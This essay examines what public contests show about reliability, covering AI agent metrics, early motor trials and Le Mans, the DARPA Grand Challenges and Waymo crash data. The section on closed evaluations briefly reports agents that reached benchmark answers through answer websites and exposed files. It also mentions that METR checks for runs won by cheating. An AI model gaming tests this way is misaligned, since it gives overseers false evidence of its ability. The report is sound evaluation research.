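# Public challenges and competitions as evidence of AI reliability

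## What makes trust in an AI system justified?

Public challenges and competitions are events with announced rules, entry open to all or to a wide range of competitors, and results that outsiders can see. Makers, clubs and governments have long used them to persuade people that new machines are dependable. Early carmakers entered motor trials and later the 24 Hours of Le Mans. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, staged the Grand Challenges for driverless vehicles. Sponsors now also offer prizes to people who can make an AI system break its rules. These events are short compared with the period of use that follows. Judging how far a result supports later reliance requires knowing what the event measured and distinguishing several terms that people often use interchangeably.

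### Reliability and capability

Reliability is how seldom a system fails over a stated amount of use under stated conditions, while capability is the best it can do, however often it fails. Suppose an AI agent, a language model that uses software tools to do things like book flights or edit code, has a 50% chance of completing a certain task on each run. Over five independent runs, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (1/2)⁵, about 97%, but its chance of succeeding every time is (1/2)⁵, about 3%. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k runs pass@k, and the chance of success in all k runs pass^k. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard of test results, uses pass@k for capability and pass^k for reliability. Someone who saw only this agent's best run would learn that it is capable but not that it is unreliable.

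Much of the news about AI progress concerns capability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models were quickly improving at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each model it measures, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. However long that horizon grows, the model still fails half the time on tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* breaks down the results of an agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on tasks close to its horizon. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A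 user who knew which tasks it always completes could rely on it for those, but the average success rate doesn't identify them.

Classical reliability engineering defines reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system will do its job without failure for a specified period under specified conditions (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). Aviation regulators, for instance, aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Such a figure is meaningful only if people have agreed what counts as a failure, what demands the system will meet and how often, and under what conditions the figure applies. None of this is settled for an agent working on the open web. The agent may reach the right answer by a forbidden method, which may or may not count as a failure, and nobody can list in advance the pages, tools and instructions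 it will encounter.

Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure four properties that recur in the safety standards of aviation, nuclear power, railways and other industries:

- consistency, or whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats the same task;
- robustness, or whether it copes when a tool breaks or a user words the request differently;
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its actual success;
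- safety, in the narrow sense of how often it breaks operating rules and how much harm results.

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on every task in two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of simulated airline customer service. Accuracy rose over the period, but the combined reliability score rose only slightly. Most models handled tool crashes well, but many had trouble when the researchers paraphrased the instructions.

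The four dimensions are a good list of what a success rate leaves out. The combined score needs more care because it is not a failure rate. Its measure of consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs on which the agent completes a task. This is 0 when the agent succeeds half the time and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails. A high score can therefore come from consistent failure, which is easy to plan around but still leaves the tasks undone. On Princeton's dashboard, the lowest-ranked agent completes under 17% of its tasks but scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, while an agent that completes half scores 0.55.

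In the plain-language summary of their work in *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan use "accuracy" for how often an agent fails and "reliability" for how it fails. Their finding that reliability lags is therefore partly a matter of definition. If an agent's accuracy on a set of tasks rises from 50% to 80%, its failure rate falls from 50% to 20%, which an engineer would call a gain in reliability on those tasks. They answer that for high-stakes, unsupervised work, the nature of the failures stops mattering only at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. A passenger or a buyer first needs to know how often the system fails. The four dimensions of reliability then describe the remaining failures.

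### Typical and worst-case behaviour

All of these measures describe typical use. Rabanser and colleagues test for natural variation and accidental faults, for example by making tools fail at random with a probability of 0.2, but they don't study attackers. Worst-case behaviour is what a system does when someone is trying to make it fail, and it has to be calculated differently.

Suppose a system fails on an input x with probability f(x), and x turns up in ordinary use with frequency P(x). The typical failure rate is the sum of P(x)·f(x) over all inputs. An attacker looks for the input with the highest f(x), regardless of P(x). A sentence that an honest customer would type once in ten million conversations adds almost nothing to the typical failure rate, but an attacker who has found it can send it every time.

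Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that must check a caller's identity before it opens an account. If the account holder calls and volunteers a booking reference, the agent may skip the check without causing harm. In typical use that shortcut might go unnoticed for years, but someone who guesses booking references could use it to open other people's accounts at will. A low failure rate in ordinary use is therefore poor evidence of resistance to attack. A system that a determined expert can break may also serve ordinary customers well.

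### Felt trust and warranted trust

Reliability is a property of an AI system and trust is a person's attitude toward it, so either can exist without the other. Jacovi and colleagues (2021) build on this distinction in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They define trust as believing that an AI model will keep to some contract and accepting being vulnerable if it does not. The contract is whatever the person is counting on, such as correct answers or equal treatment of applicants. Jacovi and colleagues argue that it must be stated, because a model can be worthy of trust under one contract and unworthy under another. They also hold that the question of trust does not arise where the person risks nothing. By that standard, it does not arise for spectators who admire the winning car at a motor race, but it does for people who buy one.

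Trust is warranted, in their terms, when the model's trustworthiness causes it. The test is to imagine making the model better or worse at keeping the contract and ask whether the person's trust would change. Their example is a program with an attractive interface. Well-funded developers tend to produce both good interfaces and good models. But if the interface is what won the user over, the user would trust a secretly damaged model behind the same screen just as much, so the trust is unwarranted even if the model happens to be excellent. People misuse a system when they trust it too much, and leave a good one unused when they trust it too little.

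Trust can pass this causal test and still be too high. A driver, for example, may trust better cars more but trust every car too much. Justified trust addresses this problem by requiring that reliance on a system be supported by evidence about how the system will behave in the use in question. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) uses the term in describing assurance, the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. Gathering this evidence does not improve the system itself. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that a user's skill in judging trust does not change the system's accuracy and can at best improve how people use it.

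Few people can inspect the inner workings of an engine or a neural network, so most evidence comes from watching how they behave. Jacovi and colleagues compare this to trusting a doctor because of a long record of correct diagnoses, or a degree from a school with hard examinations. They argue that this kind of trust is essentially trust in the evaluation, and that it is justified to the extent that only a system able to keep the contract could pass. Public challenges and competitions are also evaluations, so the same standard applies to them.

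### Three kinds of public event

Events differ in what they reward. An endurance trial, such as Le Mans, rewards entrants that keep working for a set time or distance. It produces a count of hours or miles and a list of breakdowns, which together are close to a failure rate.

A race or grand challenge rewards completing a hard task first, or best. *Federal Prize Competitions* (Crawford and Wulkan, 2021), a study of 814 contests that US agencies ran between 2010 and 2020, explains why governments like the format. The sponsor typically pays only for success, and participants carry most of the risk of failing, so the sponsor can set a goal that nobody is sure of reaching. This is a sensible way to buy an invention, but a success after ninety-nine failed attempts can earn the same prize as a success on the first try, so the result is mainly evidence of capability rather than reliability.

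An adversarial trial rewards participants for making the system fail. It is a competitive form of red teaming, which means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Organisers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that made the system break its rules. These trials provide evidence about worst-case behaviour, but they cannot show how often the system typically fails, because participants deliberately choose inputs that ordinary users would not.

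Real events can mix these kinds. In DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, which Crawford and Wulkan describe, seven computers defended software against one another for nearly twelve hours with no human help, for a first prize of $2 million. The referees gave points for demonstrating flaws in software and for security. They also took points away from any machine whose repairs interrupted the service it was protecting, which made the race partly an endurance trial. The US Defense Department then paid $8 million to develop the winner, Mayhem, into a product, and four years after the contest it awarded a $45 million contract to deploy Mayhem across its networks.

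### Closed evaluations

Developers, government institutes and contractors do much of the serious testing of AI systems in closed evaluations, whose tasks, access or full results are not public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside assessors had unusually deep access to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. Readers learn METR's conclusions and that the redactions were extensive. Jacovi and colleagues would call this trust by proxy, because the public relies on an expert's opinion of the system and therefore on the expert.

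Protecting a test's validity is a better reason for secrecy than commercial interest. A static benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items, loses its value once the answers are accessible. When the Princeton team audited its own tests, it found agents going straight to websites that hosted the answers. It also found the answers in a folder the agents could open, and file names that revealed which benchmark they were taking. Keeping tasks private guards against much of this, but outsiders then have to take the result on faith.

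### From a good result to reliance

The argument that people can rely on a system because it did well at an event has four steps, and all of them must hold. Strong evidence for one step does not make up for a failure in another. For example, a thousand faultless laps by a specially built car do not test the model sold to the public.

- The entry must be the thing people will use. For an AI model this includes the scaffold, the software that connects it to its tools; Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per benchmark and warn that others could give quite different results.
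- The conditions must resemble use, so that the tasks, users and mishaps at the event occur in something like the proportions that the system will meet afterwards.
- There must be enough trials. An agent that fails every other run has an even chance of passing a test that consists of one run, and METR publishes no time horizon at 99% success partly because measuring it would take many more tasks.
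- The organisers must report failures in full, since a failure rate needs every failure above the line and every attempt below it. That includes failures that look like successes, which is why METR's reviewers check for runs in which an agent got its score by cheating.

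## What did endurance races prove about early cars?

Around 1900, carmakers were trying to sell a machine that many people had never seen. Maryland Smith Research's *Early Auto Racing And Firm Survival* (2018) reports that in 1895 the public saw cars as dangerous novelties and playthings of the rich. No organisation yet specialised in testing and rating cars. *The Social Construction of Reputation* (Rao, 1994), a study of the American car industry from 1895 to 1912, argues that reliability and speed contests served as credentials instead, giving the winning firms a reputation for competence.

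Makers also had a commercial reason to enter. Popular magazines printed the results, according to Rice Business' *Winning Isn't Everything*, and Henry Ford recalled in 1922 that winning a race or setting a record had been "the best kind of advertising". A paper in Automotive History Review's *Proceedings of Seventh Automotive History Conference* (2008) adds that makers used victories to attract investors and revive poor sales. But the Thomas company of Buffalo, which won the 1908 race from New York to Paris, never turned its fame into lasting business.

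It was hard from the start to agree on what a contest should reward. In the Paris–Bordeaux–Paris race of 1895, Émile Levassor covered 1,178 km in about 48 hours and finished almost six hours ahead of anyone else. The official winner was Paul Koechlin, who took 11 hours longer, because the rules called for four-seat cars and Levassor's had two seats. Scientific American's *The Great Automobile Race of 1895* credits the event with establishing "the viability of the automobile", a claim about capability. The finishers showed that a car could make the journey, but 12 of the 21 qualifiers stopped along the way, so nobody could count on a car to complete it.

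### Trials against a set standard

The Automobile Club of Great Britain and Ireland held its Thousand Miles Trial in 1900 to test the cars of the day and let a sceptical public see them, as Collins (2020) explains in *The Thousand Mile Trial*. The club deliberately avoided making it a race. Motor Sport's *Veteran to Classic* describes the rules. Between 23 April and 12 May, drivers made a loop of about 1,060 miles from London to Edinburgh and back, keeping to the legal limits of 12 mph in England and 10 mph in Scotland. The club timed them on several hills and held an optional speed trial, in which the fastest car averaged 37.63 mph. It also exhibited the vehicles at the stopping places.

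Grace's Guide's *1900 One Thousand Mile Trial* lists 83 entries, of which 65 started, 51 were still running at Edinburgh and 35 got back to London. If every vehicle had faced the same risk in every mile, that would mean one dropout for roughly every 1,700 miles of driving (1,060 miles ÷ ln(65/35) ≈ 1,700 miles). This figure would have helped someone deciding whether to rely on a motor vehicle for a long journey in 1900. It was less useful for choosing a make, because it combines large Panhard cars with motor tricycles, and a handful of vehicles from one maker is too few to estimate a separate rate.

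The success rate also depends on what counts as success. It is 54% if success means getting back to London, but 18% by the count in Motor Sport, which lists only 12 successful vehicles. Three of those were Daimlers, while Grace's Guide reports that eleven Daimlers took awards. Some awards were matters of opinion. In their report, which Grace's Guide reproduces, the judges recommended the private owners' gold medal for the vehicle they thought "most meritorious", a Panhard belonging to C. S. Rolls.

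The Automobile Club of America used a more explicit scale for its 1901 endurance contest on the road from New York to Buffalo. The Horseless Age's *Report of the Endurance Contest Committee* lists 42 vehicles that finished at Rochester. An average of 12 to 15 mph earned a first-class certificate, 10 to 12 mph a second-class one, and 8 to 10 mph a third-class one. Five vehicles were too slow for any certificate. A 3½-horsepower Locomobile earned the same grade as a 30-horsepower Panhard. The club credited no vehicle with more than 15 mph on any stage, so drivers had nothing to gain by going faster.

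The committee printed each vehicle's speed for every stage, including the stages on which a vehicle fell below 8 mph or missed a checkpoint. It also recommended that future entrants fit new parts only if they had carried them on the vehicle, and that the occupants make all repairs themselves, with whatever help they could find locally. Without such a rule, a car that broke an axle and got a new one from the factory would count as a finisher, even though the same failure on an ordinary trip would have left its owner stranded.

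Some demonstrations tested one narrow claim well. In 1908 Fred Bennett, who sold Cadillacs in Britain, staged a test at the Brooklands track near London. According to Motor Sport, the Royal Automobile Club (the later name of the British club) picked three new cars from stock, had them driven ten laps and taken apart, and mixed up the parts. Two mechanics rebuilt all three cars, using forty new pieces in one of them, and all three started easily and ran again. Bennett did it for publicity, but because the club chose the cars, a buyer had good reason to think that the parts of any Cadillac in the showroom were just as interchangeable, though the test didn't show how long they would last.

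### How Le Mans became a race

The founders of Le Mans began with similar ideas. At the Paris motor show of October 1922, the journalist Charles Faroux met Georges Durand, secretary-general of the Automobile Club de l'Ouest (ACO), and Emile Coquille, the French agent for the British component maker Rudge-Whitworth. Autosport's *The origin story of the Le Mans 24 Hours* recounts that Coquille thought the industry would welcome a long trial to test and prove its latest components. Faroux worried about the poor electrical equipment of the day, according to EBSCO, and the first plan was four hours of driving in daylight and four in the dark. By most accounts, Durand suggested 24 hours.

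Faroux's rules admitted only carmakers, and only standard touring cars on public sale. Each car's target distance depended on its engine size, ranging from 920 km for 1,100 cc to 1,600 km for 6,500 cc. These targets required average speeds of only 38 to 67 km/h. Teams could replace broken parts only with spares carried in the car, and each car had to carry 60 kg of ballast per passenger seat. A car that reached its target qualified for the next year of a multi-year competition. It made no difference how far a car exceeded its target, and there was no prize for going furthest.

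Sources differ on how many cars started the first Le Mans 24 Hours, in 1923. Frankel's *Le Mans 1923* (2020) gives 35. Radio Le Mans' *1923* lists 35 entries but 33 starters, because two Voisins failed to appear, and the organisers' history, 24 Hours of Le Mans' *A century of racing*, also gives 33. Thirty of the 33 finished, although W. O. Bentley, whose company made the only British car in the field, had predicted that none would.

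It was a remarkable result for a day and a night on wet gravel and tar roads, but a car could break down badly and still finish. A stone holed the Bentley's fuel tank and left the car stranded on the circuit. Frankel describes how its co-driver, Frank Clement, borrowed a policeman's bicycle, rode to the car against the traffic with petrol cans slung round his neck, and plugged the hole with a wooden bung. The Bentley finished fourth. Water got into the lamps of several other cars, and the first retirement at Le Mans came when a small French car, a SARA, lost its lights in a corner and ran off the road. Faroux had wanted to find out about this kind of fault, and an engineer could probably learn more from a list of such failures than from the finishing order.

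The makers, however, cared about finishing order. Autosport reports that twelve of them sent established racing departments with professional drivers, and that two Chenard-Walckers and the Bentley fought for the lead for 19 hours. All three had reached their targets by the time the Bentley stopped. The Chenard-Walcker that went furthest completed 128 laps against a target of 79. A Salmson with a 1.1-litre engine did better under the rules, with 98 laps against a target of 52, but Chenard-Walcker advertised a "victory" that nobody had awarded. Bentley made the same claim in 1924 and 1927, as did Lorraine-Dietrich in 1925 and 1926. When only 22 cars started in 1927, the ACO gave in. From 1928 it offered a prize for the greatest distance, though it also kept a competition that put cars of different engine sizes on equal terms.

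### What the rivalry changed

Drivers who have to reach a target can spare the car once the target is safe, while those who have to beat a rival go as fast as the car seems likely to stand. The share of cars that finished the 24 hours fell from 91% in the first year to 29% in 1924, when only 12 of 41 starters finished. It was 33% in 1925, when 33 of 49 starters retired, according to the organisers' website, 24 Hours of Le Mans. The ACO had raised the targets for 1924, the weather that year was hot, and the teams drove harder. French and British cars surely had not become that much worse in twelve months. The share of cars that finished therefore depended on the pace and the rules as well as the machinery, and nobody could convert it into a breakdown rate for a family on tour.

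The first official distance prize, in 1928, went to a Bentley with a cracked chassis. Bentley had started three 4½-litre cars of the same type. One retired during the night after racing broke its chassis and a water pipe came loose. The winner's chassis also cracked, which loosened its radiator, but it led a Stutz into the final hours and won by barely a lap as the Stutz was losing its top gear. A team can win a race with its best car, however the others fare. Bentley could truthfully advertise the win, but a buyer would also have wanted to know that the same fault had appeared in two of the three cars.

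The entries also became less like the cars the public could buy. Even in 1923, Delage brought a one-off version of its production model with a modified engine. Officials were still enforcing the rule to some extent in 1928, when they turned away an Alfa Romeo because its entrant had removed too many standard touring parts. But from 1937 the ACO admitted cars built to the rules of the French Grand Prix, which Autosport calls the first full racing cars to contest the event. The more a manufacturer prepares a car for the race, the less its result applies to the cars it sells, and the same is true of an AI model that its developer has tuned to a test.

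Even so, racing can be a good test of a part. Engineers often overload a component to find its weak points quickly, and a brake that survives 24 hours of racing has taken more punishment than most owners will give it in months. The test is useful if ordinary cars use the same part and it wears out in the same way. Racing is a poor test of how a car holds up to rust or missed oil changes.

Autosport credits Le Mans teams with developing disc brakes, direct fuel injection, radial tyres and halogen headlamps, all of which reached road cars. The organisers' own account on 24 Hours of Le Mans traces some of these innovations to earlier work elsewhere. Disc brakes were first used on aircraft. Jaguar finished first and second with them in 1953, and Citroën then adopted them for its DS. Bosch had also developed direct injection for aircraft. Michelin had filed the patent for its radial tyre five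 years before a Lancia ran on a set at Le Mans in 1951. Halogen lamps can more plausibly be credited to the race. Ferrari first fitted them there in 1962, doubling the range of the beam, and they spread to road cars within a few years. Engineers also tried ideas at Le Mans that were not taken up, such as the gas turbine car of 1963.

### Did contests inform buyers?

Carmakers clearly thought that race results influenced customers, and later they had evidence for it. Autosport reports that Le Mans victories in the 1950s had a startling effect on sales of Ferraris and Jaguars, especially in the United States. It is harder to establish whether the results led customers to better cars. The closest thing to a test is research on which American carmakers stayed in business.

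Rao predicted that carmakers that accumulated victories between 1895 and 1912 would survive longer. Rao also expected start-ups to gain more from winning than firms that had moved into cars from another industry, because the start-ups had more to prove. The first prediction held, but Rao found no evidence for the second.

Goldfarb, Zavyalova and Pillai (2018), in *Did victories in certification contests affect the survival of organizations*, rebuilt the data from Rao's sources and some others, covering 1,176 manufacturers. Maryland Smith Research reports that in one of their datasets, 72% of the firms failed during the period and the median firm lasted two years. Among firms that raced, 35% failed and the median was 4.5 years. This comparison alone exaggerates any benefit of racing, since a company that closed within months had little time to enter a race. With more controls than Rao had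 used, firms with more victories were still less likely to fail. But finishing second or third also predicted survival, as did merely taking part. The data were insufficient to show which of these mattered most.

One explanation is that entering a contest improved a firm's reputation whatever the result, and that this was enough to bring in customers. Goldfarb and colleagues call this "loose coupling" and set out the assumptions it needs. It would count against contests as a source of information, because buyers would have been rewarding firms just for entering. The buyers' trust would also fail the test that Jacovi and colleagues propose for warranted trust, since a worse performance on the road would have done little to reduce it.

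The other explanation is that firms with better cars and better managers were more likely both to race and to survive. Goldfarb calls this the "mundane explanation" and says several of the tests fit it better. If this explanation is right, a buyer who picked a make that raced would on average have done better than one who picked at random. But the contests may have influenced few buyers, because customers could have learned which cars were good from neighbours who owned one.

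These data can't settle the matter, because neither study measured reputation. The replication used some stand-ins for firm quality, but Rice Business notes that neither study controlled for the quality of the cars that raced or the skill of the firms' managers. Rice Business still concludes that just showing up at a race "counts as a victory", which is more than a correlation can support. The lack of an advantage for start-ups is some evidence against the reputation explanation, because unknown firms should have had the most to gain from a public test.

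A firm's survival is a poor measure of how reliable its cars were, because a firm could run out of money or survive on low prices whatever the quality of its cars. To learn how well contests informed buyers, a historian would need to compare the results with how often each make broke down for the people who bought it. The two studies do support the claim that a firm that raced was more likely to be in business a few years later, which was of some use to an owner who would need spare parts. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot show whether a firm in a new industry should spend its money on entering contests or on building a better product.

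## What did the DARPA Grand Challenges prove about self-driving?

Early motor races never tested the car alone, because a skilled driver could get a weak car to the finish. DARPA's competitions had no human drivers. In 2003 the agency decided to use its prize money to speed up work on driverless ground vehicles, because Congress wanted a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. It held two desert races, in 2004 and 2005, and a contest in street traffic in 2007.

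### Two desert races

The first Grand Challenge offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to complete a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles attempted it on 13 March 2004, and none won the prize. DARPA (2006) later told Congress that the best of them, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered about 7 miles before it took a hairpin turn too fast. One crashed into a fence, another went into reverse after encountering sagebrush, and several never moved.

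DARPA doubled the prize and tried again nineteen months later. This time 195 teams applied, up from 106. DARPA staff judged videos of the vehicles and then visited 118 teams, whose vehicles each made three runs over a 200-metre course with turns and obstacles. They invited 43 teams to an eight-day qualifying event at a California speedway and let 23 of them race on 8 October 2005.

Five vehicles completed the 132 miles. Stanford University's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen, won in 6 hours 53 minutes, averaging 19.1 mph. Two vehicles from Carnegie Mellon and one from Gray Team, of Louisiana, also finished within ten hours. DARPA halted the fifth, a very large truck called TerraMax, overnight because its safety crew could not follow it in the dark. It finished the next day after nearly 13 hours of driving.

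All but one of the 23 vehicles in 2005 got further than the best vehicle of 2004. The distances are not strictly comparable, because the 2005 route was different, starting on a dry lake bed and presenting harder obstacles later. Still, five vehicles finished in 2005, when none had come close the year before. According to Scientific American's *Robot Race Backgrounder*, this surprised some veteran roboticists, who had expected the challenge to remain unmet for years.

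### Why the 2005 race was good evidence

DARPA designed the race so that teams could not prepare for the particular course. It barred them from the area around the route on 29 July, more than two months before the race, and gave them the exact route only two hours before the start. Teams therefore had to build software that could handle desert roads in general. Stanford's team developed its software over many hundreds of miles of autonomous driving in its vehicle, Stanley.

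The rules also banned human control while a vehicle was on the course. During TerraMax's long run, people intervened only to tell it to stop and restart, and to add five gallons of diesel. Afterwards DARPA published the distance every starter covered, so outsiders could see the 18 failures as well as the five successes.

Unlike the race, the qualifying event gave each team at least three tries, on a 2.5-mile course with a narrow gate, a steep hill and a tunnel that blocked GPS signals. Of the 43 teams, 23 finished at least one run, but only five completed all three. In the terms researchers now use for AI agents, that is roughly 53% for pass@3 (at least one success in three tries) and 12% for pass^3 (success in all three).

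DARPA reported that performance at the qualifier and in the race was "highly correlated", and that scores from the earlier videos and site visits also predicted the results. This is useful evidence because luck in the qualifier, held at a speedway, would not have carried over to an unfamiliar desert road. But DARPA gave no figure for the correlation, and there were exceptions. Mojavaton, the first vehicle to attempt the qualifying course, completed it but drove only 23 miles of the race.

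### What the race left untested

DARPA told Congress that the finishers could be said to "demonstrate conclusively" that autonomous vehicles can cross rugged terrain at militarily useful distances and speeds. A single finisher would have been enough to support that claim about capability. DARPA also said that the format emphasised "reliable performance", but the race provided much less evidence of reliability. The median entrant covered 26 miles. No vehicle ran the course a second time, so the results do not show whether Stanley would have finished nine times out of ten or one time in two, and any failure rate calculated from them rests on one attempt per vehicle.

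The vehicles also had more human help than "autonomous" suggests. DARPA set speed limits along the route, from 10 mph on stretches it considered unsafe at higher speeds to 40 mph on the dry lake bed, so its staff had already made some of the judgements that a driver on an unfamiliar road has to make. Driving the course at those limits would have taken about six hours, and Stanley took only 53 minutes longer.

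Some teams added their own judgements to the route. Scientific American's *Robots Come Up Short in the Grand Challenge* reports that 14 "route editors" were waiting in a trailer when an official handed Carnegie Mellon's Red Team the route on a CD at 3:20 a.m. before the 2004 race. Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* gives a similar account of 2005. The team marked gates, washouts and underpasses as slow, and at least four people checked each part of the route. The rules allowed this because they required autonomy only on the course itself. But the team's vehicles relied on two hours of expert planning as well as software, and an army sending trucks down unfamiliar roads at short notice would have needed both.

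A DARPA crew followed each vehicle with a remote stop switch and used it whenever danger seemed to be developing, so nobody saw what the vehicle would have done next. The course had no ordinary traffic, and the vehicles set off five minutes apart, so they seldom met. DARPA acknowledged that operating safely in all environments "remains a challenge", and that future military vehicles would have to work close to people in towns.

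### H1ghlander and the meaning of a ranking

The favourite in 2005 was H1ghlander, a Hummer that Carnegie Mellon entered alongside another vehicle, Sandstorm. According to Scientific American, team leader William "Red" Whittaker wanted H1ghlander to finish in 6.3 hours and Sandstorm in 7.0, and the planning software set their speeds to match. Sandstorm finished second in about 7 hours 4 minutes, almost exactly as planned. H1ghlander averaged 18.2 mph and came third in about 7 hours 15 minutes, nearly an hour behind plan. Had it kept to its plan as closely as Sandstorm did, it would have beaten Stanley by about half an hour.

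Whittaker knew at the time that something was wrong. He told Carnegie Mellon Today that five hours into the race H1ghlander was leading but "off its pace, or wounded". It navigated accurately but lacked the power to climb. In a 2008 article for the university, Koshzow blamed a fuel line. A better explanation emerged at a reunion in 2017, according to Robohub's *DARPA challenge mystery solved and how to handle Robocar failures* (2017). The Hummer had a small electronic controller for its fuel injection, and pressing on it made the engine lose power or stop. An earlier rollover may have damaged the controller.

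DARPA had called the event "in large measure a software race", since every vehicle was mechanically capable of finishing at a good speed. If the engine controller was to blame, a faulty part decided whose software came first, so the ranking gave no good reason to prefer Stanford's program to Carnegie Mellon's. Someone who wanted to use the vehicles as they stood could fairly disagree, because a truck that loses power on a hill has failed its user whatever the cause, and coping with earlier damage is part of being reliable.

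In the 2005 race, the winner finished in nearly seven hours, 11 minutes ahead of second place. That gap is weak evidence that the winner was the better vehicle, because each vehicle ran only once. A second race a week later might have reversed the order. The difference between the five vehicles that finished and the 18 that did not is much larger, and is a better guide to quality than the order of the first three.

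### The Urban Challenge

The 2007 event added traffic, which the desert races had lacked. DARPA invited 35 of 89 applicants to a qualifying event and chose 11 for the final on 3 November, held on the streets of a former air force base in Victorville, California. Each vehicle had to complete three missions totaling about 60 miles while obeying the California traffic code. That meant staying in lane, taking turns at intersections, merging, overtaking and parking. The robots shared the roads with one another and with DARPA drivers in Ford Tauruses.

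Urban Challenge officials converted dangerous or mistaken driving into time penalties, so a robot could not win by driving fast but badly. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reports that 150 officials judged the driving using the California Driver Handbook. Government Technology reports that most of the vehicles that failed to qualify had broken traffic laws.

Six of the 11 teams finished. Electronic Design reports that Carnegie Mellon's Boss won the $2 million first prize, averaging 14 mph and finishing 20 minutes ahead of Stanford's Junior. Virginia Tech came third. The Register (2007) noted that the University of Pennsylvania, MIT and Cornell also finished, but after the six-hour limit.

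MIT and Cornell finished even though their robots had run into each other. Cornell's Skynet had stopped in the road. MIT's Talos came up behind it, classified it as a stationary object and overtook it. As Talos was moving back into the lane, Skynet started forward and hit it. Neither vehicle had more than scrapes. DARPA's director told MIT Technology Review (2007) that officials had not determined who was at fault.

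The two teams then investigated the accident together, using the logs from both vehicles. Fletcher, Teller and colleagues (2008), in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened*, trace part of the problem to a reasonable design decision. As Talos moved, its changing viewpoint could make fixed objects seem to move too. To reduce these false alarms, the MIT team had the software report an object as moving only if it appeared to travel faster than 3 metres per second (about 7 mph). A slower car could therefore show up as a fixed obstacle, and Talos would plan a path around its current position without allowing for its movement. The software also gave too much weight to staying in lane and too little to keeping its distance from other vehicles. Neither robot could anticipate what the other would do next, whereas most human drivers would expect a car that has stopped in the road to set off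 again.

Talos made similar mistakes at other points in the race. Fletcher and colleagues list seven collisions or close calls between robots during the race, and Talos was involved in five of them. Ninety minutes before the Skynet collision, it collided with a robot called Caroline, which was edging towards it and which its software had also recorded as stationary. Less than an hour after the Skynet collision, it turned across the path of another slow-moving robot, Ben, for much the same reason. The results list Talos only as one of the six vehicles that finished.

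DARPA's staff influenced the results too. A human driver followed each robot in a chase car and could pause it by radio. Staff once paused a robot called Knight Rider just after it had changed lanes, while another robot, Ben, was already merging into the same lane. They then had to pause Ben to prevent a crash. DARPA also gave the teams a digital map of the roads, lanes, intersections and parking spaces 24 hours before the start.

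The Urban Challenge was harder and more realistic than the desert races, but it was still a very small test. Its eleven vehicles each had about 60 miles to drive, so together they covered at most about 660 miles, with two collisions and five close calls. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that the robots drove predictably and safely on the whole, which is fair for low-speed driving with a human ready to intervene. They also discuss the obstacles to using such robots on real city streets.

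### From the races to a taxi service

DARPA wanted to change minds as well as technology. For 2005, it sought a demonstration that "could shift perceptions within the technical and operational communities". It displayed the five finishers in the courtyard of the Pentagon and told Congress that press coverage was an essential part of the programme's impact. After the race, Whittaker predicted that the technology would bring leaps in farming, mining, road building and mail delivery. DARPA describes the six finishers of the Urban Challenge as proof to the world that autonomous urban driving could happen. DARPA's *Grand Challenge*, a later retrospective, credits the desert races with helping to create a mindset and a research community that made fleets of autonomous cars a near certainty a decade later.

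Driverless fleets did arrive, and the research community contributed a lot to them. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009. According to Robohub, it hired Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, to start the project, and Chris Urmson, who had led the work on H1ghlander, to run the engineering. The project became Waymo, which did not open a driverless taxi service to the public until 2020, in Phoenix, thirteen years after robots had shown that they could drive in traffic. The races had given people good reason to expect such cars, but no way to estimate when they would be dependable enough to carry passengers without a chase car.

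Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. They were involved in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate is one injury crash in about 1.5 million miles, a distance equal to about 25,000 runs of the Urban Challenge course. Its cars were involved in 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, about three where human drivers would have had 58.

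These are Waymo's figures about its own product, but outsiders can check much of the work. Waymo publishes its mileage and identifies each crash in the reports that federal rules require it to file. The figures for human drivers come from police records, which Waymo adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the injury-crash figures for crashes that people never report.

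Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), using crashes from 2021 to 2024. They counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers could calculate rates only for Waymo because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, and they had to rely on mileage that Waymo supplied voluntarily.

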